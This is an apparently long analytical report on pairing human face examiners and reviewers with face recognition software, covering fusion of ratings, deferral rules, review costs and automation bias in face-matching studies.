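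The researchers attribute the advantage of mixed groups to differences in how people and networks process faces. Their similarity rankings of same-person pairs agreed loosely, with an average correlation of 0.27. On different-person pairs the correlation was −0.19, so strangers who looked more alike to people tended to get lower similarity scores from the networks. The negative sign is weak evidence because it comes from only seven pairs. The larger comparisons described earlier found positive correlations for strangers, though weaker than for same-person pairs.

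### Examiners and super-recognizers as partners

Examiners and super-recognizers reach similar accuracy but use rating scales differently. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, re-analysed the 2018 ratings, which ran from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). Examiners most often chose −2 and +2, and super-recognizers −3 and +3. Averaging a person's rating with the software's score therefore gives more influence to people who favour the ends of the scale, whether or not their accuracy justifies it.

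Examiners also agreed with one another more than super-recognizers did (an average kappa of 0.48 against 0.26, calculated on the ratings). This doesn't measure how much their errors overlap, because agreement on ratings also falls when judges are less accurate or use the scale in different ways. The lower agreement might still mean that super-recognizers share fewer errors, and in the 2018 study it took only three of them to reach a median AUC of 1.0, compared with four examiners.

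Towler and colleagues found that nearly a third of super-recognizers' errors were confident judgements that two strangers were the same person. Examiners made no such errors. They rated 9.1% of the pairs inconclusive, compared with 0.3% for super-recognizers, and did so more often on pairs that super-recognizers found hard. In the 2018 data, super-recognizers were instead more likely than examiners to reject a true match with high confidence, and no more likely to match strangers with high confidence. With 13 super-recognizers in one study and 37 in the other, it is still unclear which way they are biased.

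AUC does not detect such a bias. If a person rates every pair one point too far towards "same person", the pairs stay in the same order and the AUC doesn't change. The fused score still moves half a point towards a match, and at a fixed threshold some strangers who would otherwise have failed will pass. An institution can correct for this by measuring each person's average bias on pairs with known answers and subtracting it from their ratings before fusing.

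The choice also depends on how much time is available. Examiners reported spending an average of 26 minutes on each of Towler and colleagues' 20 pairs (8.7 hours in total), and super-recognizers about 3 minutes. On a different test, examiners did no better than students when they saw each pair for 2 seconds, and outperformed them only when they had 30 seconds. The seven super-recognizers who took that test were already well ahead at 2 seconds. Towler and colleagues therefore recommend super-recognizers for quick work where missing someone is the worse error, such as surveillance, and examiners for evidence in court.

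Group membership is still a poor predictor of any one person's accuracy. In the 2018 study, each specialist group had at least one member who scored below the median student, and each group except the students had at least one member who made no errors. An institution that wants to choose partners well therefore has to test individuals.

### The proximal accuracy rule

In 2025, Phillips and colleagues proposed what they call the proximal accuracy rule for choosing among tested individuals. Under this rule, two judges' ratings are combined only when the judges are similarly accurate. Earlier research had found the same pattern in simple visual tasks and among doctors diagnosing cancer from mammograms and photographs of skin. No one had tested it on pairings of a person with a machine.

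They first used data from 73 people (27 examiners, 32 students, and 14 attendees of a professional meeting on face identification who had no face training). Each had rated 84 pairs of face images, half showing the same person, after seeing each pair for up to 30 seconds. The machine was a network from 2015 with an AUC of 0.947 on these pairs. The smaller the difference between a person's AUC and the machine's, the larger the team gain in AUC, with a correlation of −0.90. Across all 2,628 possible pairings of two people, the correlation was −0.74.

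The researchers then looked for the largest difference in AUC at which pairing a person with the machine still helps, and called the range up to that point the critical fusion zone. At each of a series of cut-offs, they averaged the ratings of each person inside the cut-off with the machine's scores, and used the machine's scores alone for everyone else. The group's average AUC peaked at a cut-off of 0.092, so a person with an AUC of 0.855 could still improve the results of a machine with an AUC of 0.947.

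They repeated the analysis on the 20 pairs and 184 people of the 2018 study, using that study's best network as the machine. The correlation was −0.85 and the cut-off was 0.188, so people with an AUC of about 0.77 or higher qualify.

| Arrangement | 84 pairs, 73 people | 20 pairs, 184 people |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Everyone fused with the machine | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Selective fusion (machine alone outside the zone) | 0.969 | 0.975 |
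| Best human pairs | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| Random human pairs | 0.946 | 0.874 |

On the first test, fusing everyone with the machine helped on average, but 18 of the 73 pairings (24.66%) did worse than the machine's AUC of 0.947, and the worst had an AUC of 0.874. Under selective fusion, no result fell below the machine's. On the second test, fusing everyone brought the average below the machine's. The median pairing still did better than the machine alone, so a minority of weak partners pulled the average down.

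The "best human pairs" come from a method that divides the whole group into pairs, using each person once, to make the average fused AUC as high as possible. On the first test, the difference between these pairs and selective fusion could have been due to chance, and on the second, selective fusion did better. Human pairing has to include everyone, even the people with the poorest judgement, whereas selective fusion can replace them with the machine. An institution that can't match its people carefully would get much less from human pairs, as the random pairings show.

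### How far to trust the cut-off

Phillips and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same ratings they used to judge it. A cut-off of zero leaves nearly every decision to the machine, and a very high one fuses everyone. Selective fusion uses whichever cut-off gave the best average, so its average could not have been lower than the average from fusing everyone. Its measured advantage over fusing everyone (0.969 against 0.962 on the first test) therefore comes partly from choosing the cut-off in hindsight. The best human pairs benefit even more from hindsight, because the method picks them from an enormous number of possible arrangements. To measure the real advantage, researchers would have to set the cut-off on one set of photographs and apply it to another.

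Each person's AUC is also uncertain. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.77 to 0.94 for a person who scores 0.855 on 84 pairs, so someone measured at the edge of the zone might be as accurate as the machine, or about twice as far below it as the score suggests. For a score of 0.77 on 20 pairs, the interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.98, so an institution can't use a test that short to decide whom to exclude.

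The correlation of −0.90 is less surprising given that every person on the first test was paired with the same machine. For anyone less accurate than the machine, it shows little more than that better judges produce better averages. The group also ranged from students to examiners. The difference in accuracy accounts for about 81% of the variation in team gain (0.90 squared). The other 19% comes from everything else, including how far each person's errors overlap with the machine's. Among people of similar accuracy, such as the staff of one forensic laboratory, overlap would explain a larger share.

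Phillips and colleagues did not measure overlap, but it may explain why the two zones differ so much in width. In the bell-curve model, the higher the correlation r between two judges' impressions, the closer their abilities must be for plain averaging to help. The cut-off on the first test fits an r of about 0.37, and the cut-off on the second fits about 0.02, which is almost complete independence. Towler and colleagues' correlations for similarly hard pairs, 0.27 and −0.19, also average close to zero. An institution's everyday photographs would probably give a higher r and a narrower zone, because they mix easy pairs with hard ones and both judges find the same pairs easy or hard.

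The zone applies only to plain averaging, so a person outside it can still have some information to offer. For the machine with an AUC of 0.947 and an r of 0.37, a person with an AUC of 0.80 is outside the zone. In the bell-curve model, averaging lowers the AUC to about 0.93, but giving the machine's score about five times the weight of the person's rating raises it to about 0.949. That gain over the machine alone is tiny, and the weights would have to come from records of both judges.

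An accuracy difference measured on one set of photographs may not hold on another. The network with an AUC of 0.947 on the first test comes from the same 2015 publication as the network that scored 0.68 on the hard pairs of the 2018 study. Such a network would be about as accurate as a good examiner on the first set of photographs and much less accurate on the second. An institution that measures the difference on its own photographs already has the person's ratings and the machine's scores for the same pairs, so it can fuse them and see whether the person helps.

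### When the software makes almost no errors

The networks in the 2025 paper date from 2015 and 2017, and the best current programs are far more accurate. NIST continually tests verification programs that developers submit. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* reports the results from autumn 2026. On police mugshots, the four leading programs fail to match 0.20% of same-person pairs, at a threshold at which they wrongly match one pair of strangers in 100,000. This means 99.8% of same-person pairs score higher than 99.999% of different-person pairs, so the AUC is at least 0.998.

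The zone shrinks as the software improves. The table shows the bell-curve model's results for plain averaging in two cases, one with an r of 0.37, which fits the first test, and one with fully independent impressions.

| Software's AUC | Lowest AUC at which a person helps, r = 0.37 | Lowest AUC at which a person helps, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.947 | 0.855 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.936 | 0.83 |
| 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.88 |
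| 0.9999 | 0.993 | 0.94 |

When the software's AUC is 0.998 and r is 0.37, a person's AUC has to be within about 0.03 of the software's, instead of within 0.09. Both have to be measured on the same kind of photographs, and people also do better on clear mugshots than on the hard pairs used in research tests. Even so, few untrained people are likely to reach 0.97, and Towler and colleagues note that passport officers have made about as many errors as the average person in some studies.

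AUC also makes people look more useful than they would be at the thresholds institutions use, because it covers every possible threshold. A border system may allow only one false match in a million. In the 2018 study, examiners gave 0.9% of the different-person pairs their highest "same person" rating. They would do this far less often on ordinary pairs, but even rare errors would push some strangers' fused scores over the threshold. At one in a million, a few such errors could outnumber the software's own false matches.

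Having people rate every comparison would also waste time. The best programs miss 0.14% of true matches between a visa photograph and a picture taken at the border, or 1,400 per million genuine travellers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026). A person who spent 30 seconds on each of the million comparisons would need more than 8,000 hours to look for those errors.

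Many programs in use are much weaker. Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* reports that about three in ten of the programs NIST has tested on visa and border photographs miss more than 2.5% of true matches when they allow one false match in a million. Image quality matters as much as the program. On photographs from self-service kiosks, the best program misses 0.53% of true matches, but the next best miss between 3.7% and 4%. A well-chosen person could still improve the results of weaker software, or of good software working with poor photographs.

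### Accuracy and accountability

If accuracy is the only goal, the evidence supports excluding people whose judgement makes the result worse. Selective fusion replaced at least 18 of the 73 people on the first test, because every pairing that did worse than the machine had to fall outside the zone. Selection also benefits the people whose photographs are compared, because without it, a traveller or suspect whose case goes to a weak judge gets a less accurate decision than the software would have made alone. By the same reasoning, an institution with near-perfect software and clear photographs should stop averaging in all human ratings.

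Phillips and colleagues nevertheless consider keeping a person involved a benefit to society in its own right, and Towler and colleagues point out that legislation and public opinion often demand human oversight. Unlike a similarity score, an examiner can explain to a court which features support a conclusion and answer questions about them. A competent person is also a safeguard if the software performs badly in conditions that no one has tested. If an institution had relied on the 2015 network because of its result of 0.947, then used it on photographs like those in the 2018 study, a good examiner would have been much more accurate than the network.

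The effect of keeping everyone depends on the people and the software. On the second test, fusing the judgments of all 184 people with the machine's lowered the average AUC from 0.958 to 0.944. On the first test, fusing everyone's judgments with the machine's raised it from 0.947 to 0.962.

However, a person can be accountable for a decision without their rating being part of the score. They can check that the photographs belong to the right case, weigh other evidence such as where a suspect was at the time, and refuse to act on a match. None of these tasks requires skill with faces. Averaging can weaken accountability, because an examiner can explain their own rating but not the combined score. A court is better off receiving the examiner's opinion and the software's score separately, with an explanation of how the institution combined them.

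The two aims conflict when the person responsible may overrule the software based on how the faces look. Their skill with faces then matters again, so before giving someone this power, an institution needs to test them on the kind of photographs they will judge.

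## Which cases to send to a person

People are slower and more expensive than software, and they sometimes overturn correct answers, so an institution has to choose which comparisons its reviewers will see. Reviewers can check every comparison, only those nearest the threshold, or only those where two programs disagree. The institution can also train a rule on past records to pick the comparisons, an approach called learning to defer.

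### When a review pays

Suppose the reviewer's answer replaces the software's. The expected benefit of reviewing one case is

q × c × (cost of the error corrected) − (1 − q) × b × (cost of the error introduced) − cost of the reviewer's time

Here q is the chance that the software is wrong on the case, c is the person's coverage, and b is the chance that the person is wrong when the software is right. In face comparison, the error that a good override removes is the opposite kind from the error that a bad override creates. If the software declared a match, the first is a false positive and the second is a false negative.

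If both kinds of error are equally bad and review time doesn't matter, a review helps when q × c, the share of cases it corrects, is greater than (1 − q) × b, the share it makes wrong. In the face study, at least one program erred on 6.6% of the pairs, and the panel's coverage was about 75%. A panel that overturned more than about 5% of the right answers would add more errors than it removed. For a program that errs on 0.2% of cases, the limit at the same coverage is 0.15%, or one right answer in about 670.

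Research on deferral states the same condition in another form. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the standard rule, which passes a case to the person when they are at least as likely to be right as the model. The person is right with probability q × c + (1 − q) × (1 − b) and the model with probability 1 − q, so the person gets the case when q × c is at least (1 − q) × b. This rule leaves out the reviewer's time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) accounts for it by adding 0.05 of an error each time the system consults an expert.

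At the crowd workers' pay and speed, a panel of three costs 21p and takes 90 seconds of work per pair. If an institution values a corrected error at £10, a review is worth paying for when the net chance of a correction is above 2.1%.

### Reviewing everything

Full review is the only option that puts every confident machine error in front of a person. It works if people seldom err on cases that are easy for the software, because most cases are. The face study doesn't settle this for same-person pairs, because its panels judged only 90 of the easy ones. Reviewing all 5,460 pairs would have taken the panel about 136 hours and cost about £1,150.

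Long sessions can also make reviewers less accurate. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. At an institution that reviews every case, b may therefore rise during the day while q stays the same.

### Reviewing the cases nearest the threshold

When scores are calibrated, the software is likely to be wrong on cases that score near the threshold. If the person were equally accurate on every case, say 90%, the standard rule would reduce to sending the person every case on which the software's confidence was below 90%. But people also find many of those cases hard, so their accuracy tends to fall along with the software's.

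Sending only doubtful cases to a person misses the program's confident errors. Suppose a program makes 10,000 comparisons, 9,900 with 99% confidence and 100 with 70% confidence. If its confidence is accurate, it makes about 99 errors among the confident cases and 30 among the doubtful ones. A perfect reviewer who saw all 100 doubtful cases would still leave 99 of the 129 errors in place. As software improves, more cases move into the confident group, and a larger share of the remaining errors can be there. Checking a small random sample of confident cases would correct few of these errors, but it would show how common they are.

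Knoche and Rigoll (2023), in *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases*, tested this kind of review on four sets of 6,000 face pairs, one each for differences in age, pose and image quality, and one for face masks. Three networks (ArcFace, FaceTrans and ProdPoly) judged every pair and gave a certainty from 0 to 100%. Sixty volunteers then judged every pair on which at least one network was less than 50% certain, plus a sample from the whole range of certainty, for a total of 7,445 pairs. One volunteer judged each pair without seeing the networks' answers and rated their own certainty on a slider.

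The combination rule kept the network's answer if the network was at least 37% certain. Below that, it switched to the person's answer if the person was more than 11% certain and at least 5 points more certain than the network. The table shows the net number of errors the rule removed and the number of human decisions it used.

| Test set | ArcFace | FaceTrans | ProdPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age differences | 11 from 241 decisions | 0 from 187 | 6 from 17 |
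| Pose differences | 28 from 470 | 9 from 311 | 4 from 125 |
| Masks | 141 from 1,871 | 4 from 778 | 3 from 325 |
| Image quality | 23 from 257 | 10 from 172 | 69 from 605 |

Two combinations of network and test set account for 210 of the 308 errors removed, and the network was weak in both. ArcFace was right on only 73.5% of the masked pairs, and ProdPoly on 86.9% of the pairs with differing quality. Across the other ten combinations, people removed 98 errors in 2,883 decisions. At the average of 10.7 seconds per decision, they worked about five minutes for each error removed. FaceTrans gained nothing on age differences, although Knoche and Rigoll write that their method beats the individual networks on all the test sets.

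The volunteers added little on most doubtful pairs. The rule began to consult people when the networks' certainty fell to 37%, but on average the volunteers beat the networks only where certainty was below 10%. In a preliminary test of 40 pairs covering the whole range of certainty, the volunteers were right on 83% of the different-person pairs and 51% of the same-person pairs. Knoche and Rigoll don't explain how they chose the three cut-offs. If they tuned the cut-offs on the same pairs they used to measure the gains, the gains would be smaller on new photographs.

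### Reviewing the cases where two programs disagree

When two programs give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If an institution sends people only the disagreements, every case they review includes an error by one of the programs. IR50 and LightCNN disagreed on 226 of the 5,460 pairs in the face study, about 4%.

This method relies on the two programs sharing few errors, because it never sends a person an error that they share, however doubtful the scores are. IR50 and LightCNN shared 137 errors, including 33 false positives. The panel missed only 6 false positives in all, so it caught at least 27 of these 33.

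We estimate that the panel would get at most 61 of the 226 disagreements wrong. This limit uses the panel's error rates on all the machine's errors, which should overstate its errors on the disagreements because people did better on pairs that only one program got wrong than on the shared errors. The 137 shared errors would remain, so the total would be between 137 and 198 errors, compared with 231 for IR50 alone, an improvement of 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points. A panel of three would need under six hours to review the disagreements.

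Two programs trained on different photographs might share fewer errors, so more of their mistakes would go to people. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) studied four commercial programs in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*. For each program, they selected the nine pairs of strangers that best fitted a set of score bands. Only three of these pairs appeared on more than one program's list. This is weak evidence of low overlap, because a pair could have fooled a second program without making its list.

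### What the review-order simulation shows

Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues combined the two methods in a simulation. They started from the programs' answers and had people review the pairs in order, beginning with those on which the programs disagreed or had low confidence. After 10% of the reviewing effort, this had corrected 148 pairs, 98 showing different people and 50 showing the same person. The same effort without any ordering corrected 27. The 148 corrections raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, which the researchers round to 3.

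The starting accuracy was 93.5%, lower than that of either program alone (95.8% for IR50 and 95.1% for LightCNN), because the rule counts a machine error whenever at least one program is wrong. The rule also favours reviewing disagreements first, since every pair on which the programs disagree counts as a machine error.

An institution could have used IR50 instead and started with 231 errors. The ordered review leaves 215 of the 363 counted errors, only 16 fewer than IR50 makes alone. The gain over the better program is about 0.3 points, or 0.4 if we add the 2.7 points to the reported 93.5%. Ordering the reviews still found far more errors than reviewing at random, but most of the 3 points comes from the low baseline.

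The reported "546 human annotations" could mean 546 pairs with three people judging each, or 546 individual answers covering 182 pairs. The first reading fits better. A tenth of the 5,460 pairs is 546, and an unordered review of that many pairs would include about 36 of the 363 machine errors. At the panel's coverage, people would correct 26 to 29 of those, close to the reported 27. A review of 182 pairs would correct only about 9. The 98 corrected false positives also support the first reading. The programs disagreed on only 93 different-person pairs, so a review of 182 pairs that began with the disagreements could not have corrected 98.

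On this reading, the simulated review needed 1,638 individual answers, which would take about 14 hours and cost about £115. That is 77p for each of the 148 corrections, but about £7 for each of the 16 errors removed compared with using IR50 alone.

The 50 corrections on same-person pairs are fewer than expected. The programs disagreed on 133 of these pairs, and the panel would have corrected at least 78 of them. The 50 may be a net figure, after subtracting true matches that people wrongly rejected later in the review. If so, the institution would have done better to stop the review once people had seen the pairs the programs disagreed on. It is uncertain how many errors people would introduce after that point, because they judged only a small sample of the easy pairs.

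### Training a deferral rule

Confidence and disagreement describe only the machine. A trained rule also uses records of the person's answers to predict whether the person or the machine is more likely to be right on a given case. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) trained one predictor for the person's errors and another for the machine's, and ranked cases by the difference between the two predictions. This beat both full automation and purely human work. Ranking by the machine's uncertainty alone did too, but by less.

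Mou and colleagues describe a common way to build the rule into the model. The model has one output for each possible answer and an extra output that means "pass this to the person". During training, the extra output is rewarded whenever the person was right on that example. In use, the system passes the case to the person if the extra output is the highest. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) adds that a model trained to handle every case alone is often not the best model to use with a person, since part of its training goes toward cases that the person will take.

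A trained rule can catch some of the software's confident errors if they have something visible in common. For example, it might learn that people are nearly always right when the software matches two faces that differ in apparent gender, and send those pairs to a person whatever their score. It can't learn this if its training records cover only the doubtful cases that earlier reviewers saw. The institution also has to ask people to judge a random sample of confident cases, and the sample has to be large because errors there are rare. The rule still can't catch confident errors that look just like confident correct answers.

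Training can also go wrong in less obvious ways. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) compared methods that choose between a model and several experts. In one test, where the experts were other models, one method deferred every case, and several others made the original model less accurate.

Most of this work also assumes that the person's accuracy stays the same. Mou and colleagues built a system that instead tracks how the person's accuracy changes over a session, partly by using feedback on recent answers. They tested it on image labelling with simulated people who followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. The system was right on 93.7% to 94.8% of the images, compared with 90.4% to 93.9% for a standard deferral rule. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar, though the smallest could have been due to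 chance. They chose annotators whose accuracy changed markedly, so the gains would be smaller with a steadier reviewer. A system that rarely defers also has little way of detecting that a tired reviewer has recovered, because it gets feedback only on the cases it sends.

The mix of cases sent to people can change how well they judge them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that deferral rules tend to send people too many cases from rare categories. Three such rules each sent people a tenth of a set of chest X-rays, but 38% to 48% of the images in a category that made up 3% of the training data. The researchers then asked 226 people to each sort 150 galaxy images into "smooth" and "non-smooth". People were right on 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but on only 62% when 90% were. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell when they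 were in the majority.

Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mixture and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. Research on airport screening and other visual searches has found the opposite pattern, in which people miss rare targets. It isn't clear which effect would dominate when people compare faces, so an institution should test its reviewers on the mixture of cases its rule will send them.

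### How the threshold changes the choice

A stricter threshold removes the false positives that people catch most easily. Edakoth and colleagues measured this with 801 untrained volunteers, who each judged nine pairs of strangers and three same-person pairs chosen using one commercial program's scores. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the stranger pairs that a program would match at a threshold allowing one false match in 1,000 but not at one in 10,000. They wrongly accepted 21% of the stranger pairs that would still match at one in 100,000.

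The rate at which people detected false positives fell from about 91% to 79%, so the rate at which they missed them more than doubled. Edakoth and colleagues incorrectly write that the detection rate "dropped by more than half".

The four programs had similar accuracy, but in the strictest band the volunteers' estimated miss rates ranged from about 17% for two of them to 29% for another. If that difference is real, an institution should consider it when choosing software. But each figure comes from only three pairs of faces, so one unusually convincing pair of strangers could account for much of the difference.

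Strict settings still leave fewer false matches after review. In a million comparisons between strangers, a setting that allows one false match in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and volunteers like these would miss about 88 of them. A setting of one in 100,000 produces 10, and they would miss about 2. Reviewing matches may not be worthwhile, though, because the volunteers recognised only 67% of the same-person pairs and would have wrongly rejected the rest.

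If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, and people catch 79% of false matches but reject 33% of true ones, reviewing matches reduces the total harm from errors only if at least 29% of them are false. That minimum falls to 4% if a false positive is ten times as bad, and to 0.4% if it is 100 times as bad. These figures may be too high for everyday use. The same-person pairs were the lowest-scoring ones that still passed the strictest threshold, and three-quarters of the pairs each volunteer saw showed strangers, which may have made volunteers more inclined to answer "different people".

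The relative cost of the two errors also determines which scores are worth having a person review. For a calibrated score s, the expected cost of the software's best decision is the smaller of s × (cost of a false negative) and (1 − s) × (cost of a false positive). A review is worthwhile if the person's expected cost, including their time, is lower. The table applies this rule to reviewers who are as accurate as the volunteers were in the strictest band, assuming the same accuracy at every score. Costs are in units of the less serious error, and the last column includes a cost of 0.05 for each review.

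| Relative cost of errors | Best threshold | Scores worth reviewing, time free | Scores worth reviewing, time charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.24 to 0.71 | 0.30 to 0.66 |
| False positive three times as bad | 0.75 | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.52 to 0.86 |
| False negative three times as bad | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.44 | 0.12 to 0.42 |

A pair with a score of 0.8 is worth reviewing only if false positives are the more serious error. A pair at 0.4 is not worth reviewing in that case, because a reviewer this likely to accept photos of different people as a match is a greater risk than rejecting the pair, but it is worth reviewing in the other two cases. An institution that raises its threshold but still sends reviewers pairs scoring around 0.5 will therefore waste much of their time.

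With a strict threshold, most of the remaining errors are false negatives. A company that uses a strict threshold at its office door would probably do better to ask a rejected employee for another photograph than to pay a reviewer who recognises two out of three same-person pairs. With a lenient threshold, as in a search for a missing person, reviewing the matches is a better use of people's time.

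## Whether to show the person the software's answer

An institution that sends a comparison to a reviewer must also decide whether to show the reviewer the software's answer. The panels in the face study judged every pair without seeing it, so their coverage of 71% to 79% describes people whom the software did not influence. An officer who monitors passport gates, by contrast, reviews decisions that the software has already made.

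The reviewer can see the software's answer from the start, see it only after giving their own answer and then revise, or never see it, in which case a formula combines the two ratings.

### How advice creates overlap

Suppose the software makes 100 errors, and a person judging alone gets 80 of those cases right, so coverage is 80%. If the same person sees the software's answers and accepts the wrong one in a quarter of those 80 cases, they catch only 60 errors. The other 20 become shared errors, although the photographs are the same.

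In general, the share of the software's errors that a review catches is

c × (1 − w)

where c is coverage and w is the share of wrong contrary answers to which the person gives way. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little checking, raises w. Coverage measured on independent answers therefore overstates what a review will catch whenever w is above zero. (The formula leaves out the rare cases where a person rejects a wrong answer that they would have given themselves.)

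Giving way also has a benefit, because the person abandons some mistaken objections. Let r be the share of right contrary answers that the person accepts. With q as the software's error rate and b as the person's error rate on cases the software gets right, the earlier condition for a review to remove more errors than it adds, q × c > (1 − q) × b, becomes

q × c × (1 − w) > (1 − q) × b × (1 − r)

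Seeing the answer makes this condition easier to meet only if r is larger than w, meaning that people give way more often when the software is right than when it is wrong. A person who always gives way has r and w both equal to 1 and contributes nothing.

### Labels that were right half the time

Howard and colleagues used labels that carried no information to test how advice affects people's judgments of faces. In May 2019, paid volunteers in Maryland rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certain that the pair showed one person to certain that it showed two. A control group saw only the faces. The others also saw the label "same person" or "different people" and believed that a computer, or another human, had made that decision. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest. The analysis covers 343 people and excludes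 33 others who misjudged a pair of celebrities.

| Label | Strangers accepted as one person | Same-person pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The volunteers detected 81% of the stranger pairs without a label, but only 75% of those wrongly labelled "same person" (false positives). They recognised 70% of the same-person pairs without a label and 66% of those wrongly labelled "different people" (false negatives). The difference between the two labels is well established. The comparison with no label is less certain, because a different group gave those answers and the confidence intervals overlap.

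Howard and colleagues found no clear change in the volunteers' ability to tell same-person pairs from strangers. That ability should have declined if labels distract people from the faces, as suggested by Fysh and Bindemann, who had run a similar experiment earlier. Instead, the labels changed how much resemblance the volunteers needed to answer "same person": less after seeing that label and more after seeing the other. On average, their ratings differed by 0.39 of a step between the two labels. It made almost no difference whether the label was said to come from a person or a computer, even though 18% of the volunteers asked about other people's ability to identify a face distrusted it, compared with 8% of those asked about computers.

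Telling people to ignore the software's answer may not stop it from influencing them. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people in Fysh and Bindemann's experiment followed the labels even when told to ignore them. Its own main finding is that people rely more on the software under time pressure. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* reports that people also rely on it more when masks cover part of the faces. Time pressure and masks are both common at a border or a shop counter, so the software's influence may be larger there than in an unhurried test.

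### Advice from an accurate program

Labels that are wrong half the time are unlike the answers of modern software, and people may rely on them less. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, gave people much more accurate advice. Across five experiments, volunteers recruited online judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84 with the line "Computer says: same" or "Computer says: different" above their answer. Control groups saw "offline" instead. Half of the pairs showed the same person twice.

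The answers came from a real network, but it got all 168 pairs right, so Carragher and Hancock created errors by reversing some of its answers. They did this for pairs whose scores were close to the threshold in the first four experiments, and for pairs that people found either very easy or very hard in the fifth.

The table covers every group with an accurate aid. Its last column is calculated from the published accuracies. The lower figure applies if people accepted all of the aid's wrong answers, and the higher figure applies if they accepted none.

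| Condition | Aid alone | People alone | People with aid | Right answers overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% | 14–17% |
| Answer and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% | 11–14% |
| Less accurate aid, accuracy disclosed | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% | 10–17% |
| Less accurate aid, accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% | 13–20% |
| Aid wrong on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% | 8–19% |
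| Aid wrong on hard pairs | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% | 8–19% |

The advice made people more accurate by 7 to 10 points in every condition, but they never matched the aid. In the first row, the aid made two errors in 84 pairs, and the average person using it made about 14. That person therefore overrode at least about 12 of the aid's right answers, despite having read beforehand that it would be right on 97.6% of the pairs.

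People accepted wrong answers too. In the first experiment, their accuracy on different-person pairs that the aid called "same" fell by 15 points from its level without advice, while the control group's fell by 3 on those pairs. On same-person pairs that the aid called "different", their accuracy fell by 5 points while the control group's rose by 5. Relative to the control group, wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by 12 points for false positives and 10 for false negatives, about twice what Howard and colleagues found. These figures rest on only two pairs of each kind.

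The last two rows show a direct test of whether complementary errors help. Volunteers in the earlier experiments, judging alone, had been right on about 96% of the easy pairs that one aid got wrong and about 45% of the hard pairs that the other got wrong. These percentages are coverage, and they put the ceiling at 99.6% and 94.7%, respectively. Carragher and Hancock predicted that people would outperform the aid that erred on easy pairs by correcting its obvious mistakes. Both groups ended at about 83%, below the 90.5% that either aid achieved alone, and accuracy fell even on easy pairs when the aid was wrong about them. Coverage was more than twice as high for the aid that erred on easy pairs, but this had no measurable effect on the final decisions.

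Two further groups resisted a bad aid. Its answers were right only 54.8% of the time, and the groups' accuracy didn't change, even though one group had read only that the aid would be right on "most" trials. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people judge an aid by the mistakes they notice. That would protect reviewers from very poor software, but accurate software makes few mistakes for them to notice.

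### What the best possible use of the advice would achieve

The signal-detection model shows how far people were from using the advice well. The volunteers in the first row had an average ability of 1.67 when working alone. The aid was right 41 times in 42, so the odds favoured its answer by 41 to 1 before anyone looked at the faces. A reviewer making the best use of the aid would overrule it only if what they saw in the faces was more than 41 times as likely under the opposite answer as under the aid's.

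If the errors were independent, such a reviewer would correct about 8% of the aid's errors and override about 0.1% of its right answers, raising accuracy from 97.6% to 97.7%. The volunteers overrode at least 14% of the right answers. Moving the threshold towards the software's answer is necessary when the software is accurate, but a mistake when the label is worthless, as in the Maryland test. People moved somewhat in both cases, which was far too little when the software was accurate and too much in the Maryland test.

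The gain of 0.1 points also shows that an average person who saw only this aid's yes or no could barely have beaten it. A specialist with an ability of 3, who is right 93% of the time alone, could correct about 60% of the aid's errors and reach 98.8% accuracy. This supports the earlier advice to test reviewers before letting them overrule the software.

### Scores, trust and rare impostors

People could in principle use similarity scores to judge when to doubt the software. In Carragher and Hancock's second experiment, the aid's two wrong answers had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, and every right answer was further from the threshold of 0.5. Someone who overruled the aid on those two pairs and accepted everything else would have made no errors. People who saw the scores averaged 86.6% correct, compared with 83.5% for people in the first experiment, who saw only the aid's answers. The difference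 could have been due to chance.

*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports experiments closer to working conditions. Only 16 of the 160 pairs showed different people, the faces reflected London's ethnic mix, and the advice was the unaltered output of a real program. Participants rated each pair unaided, then rated it again after seeing the program's output. One group of 54 saw the similarity score and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the decision shifted towards "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs.

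The program was right on all 160 pairs, and participants knew that it had scored above 99.9% on similar tests. Copying its answers would have given a perfect score, but no participant got one. So answering first did not stop people from overriding right answers. Because the program made no errors, the experiments cannot show how often people would accept a wrong answer.

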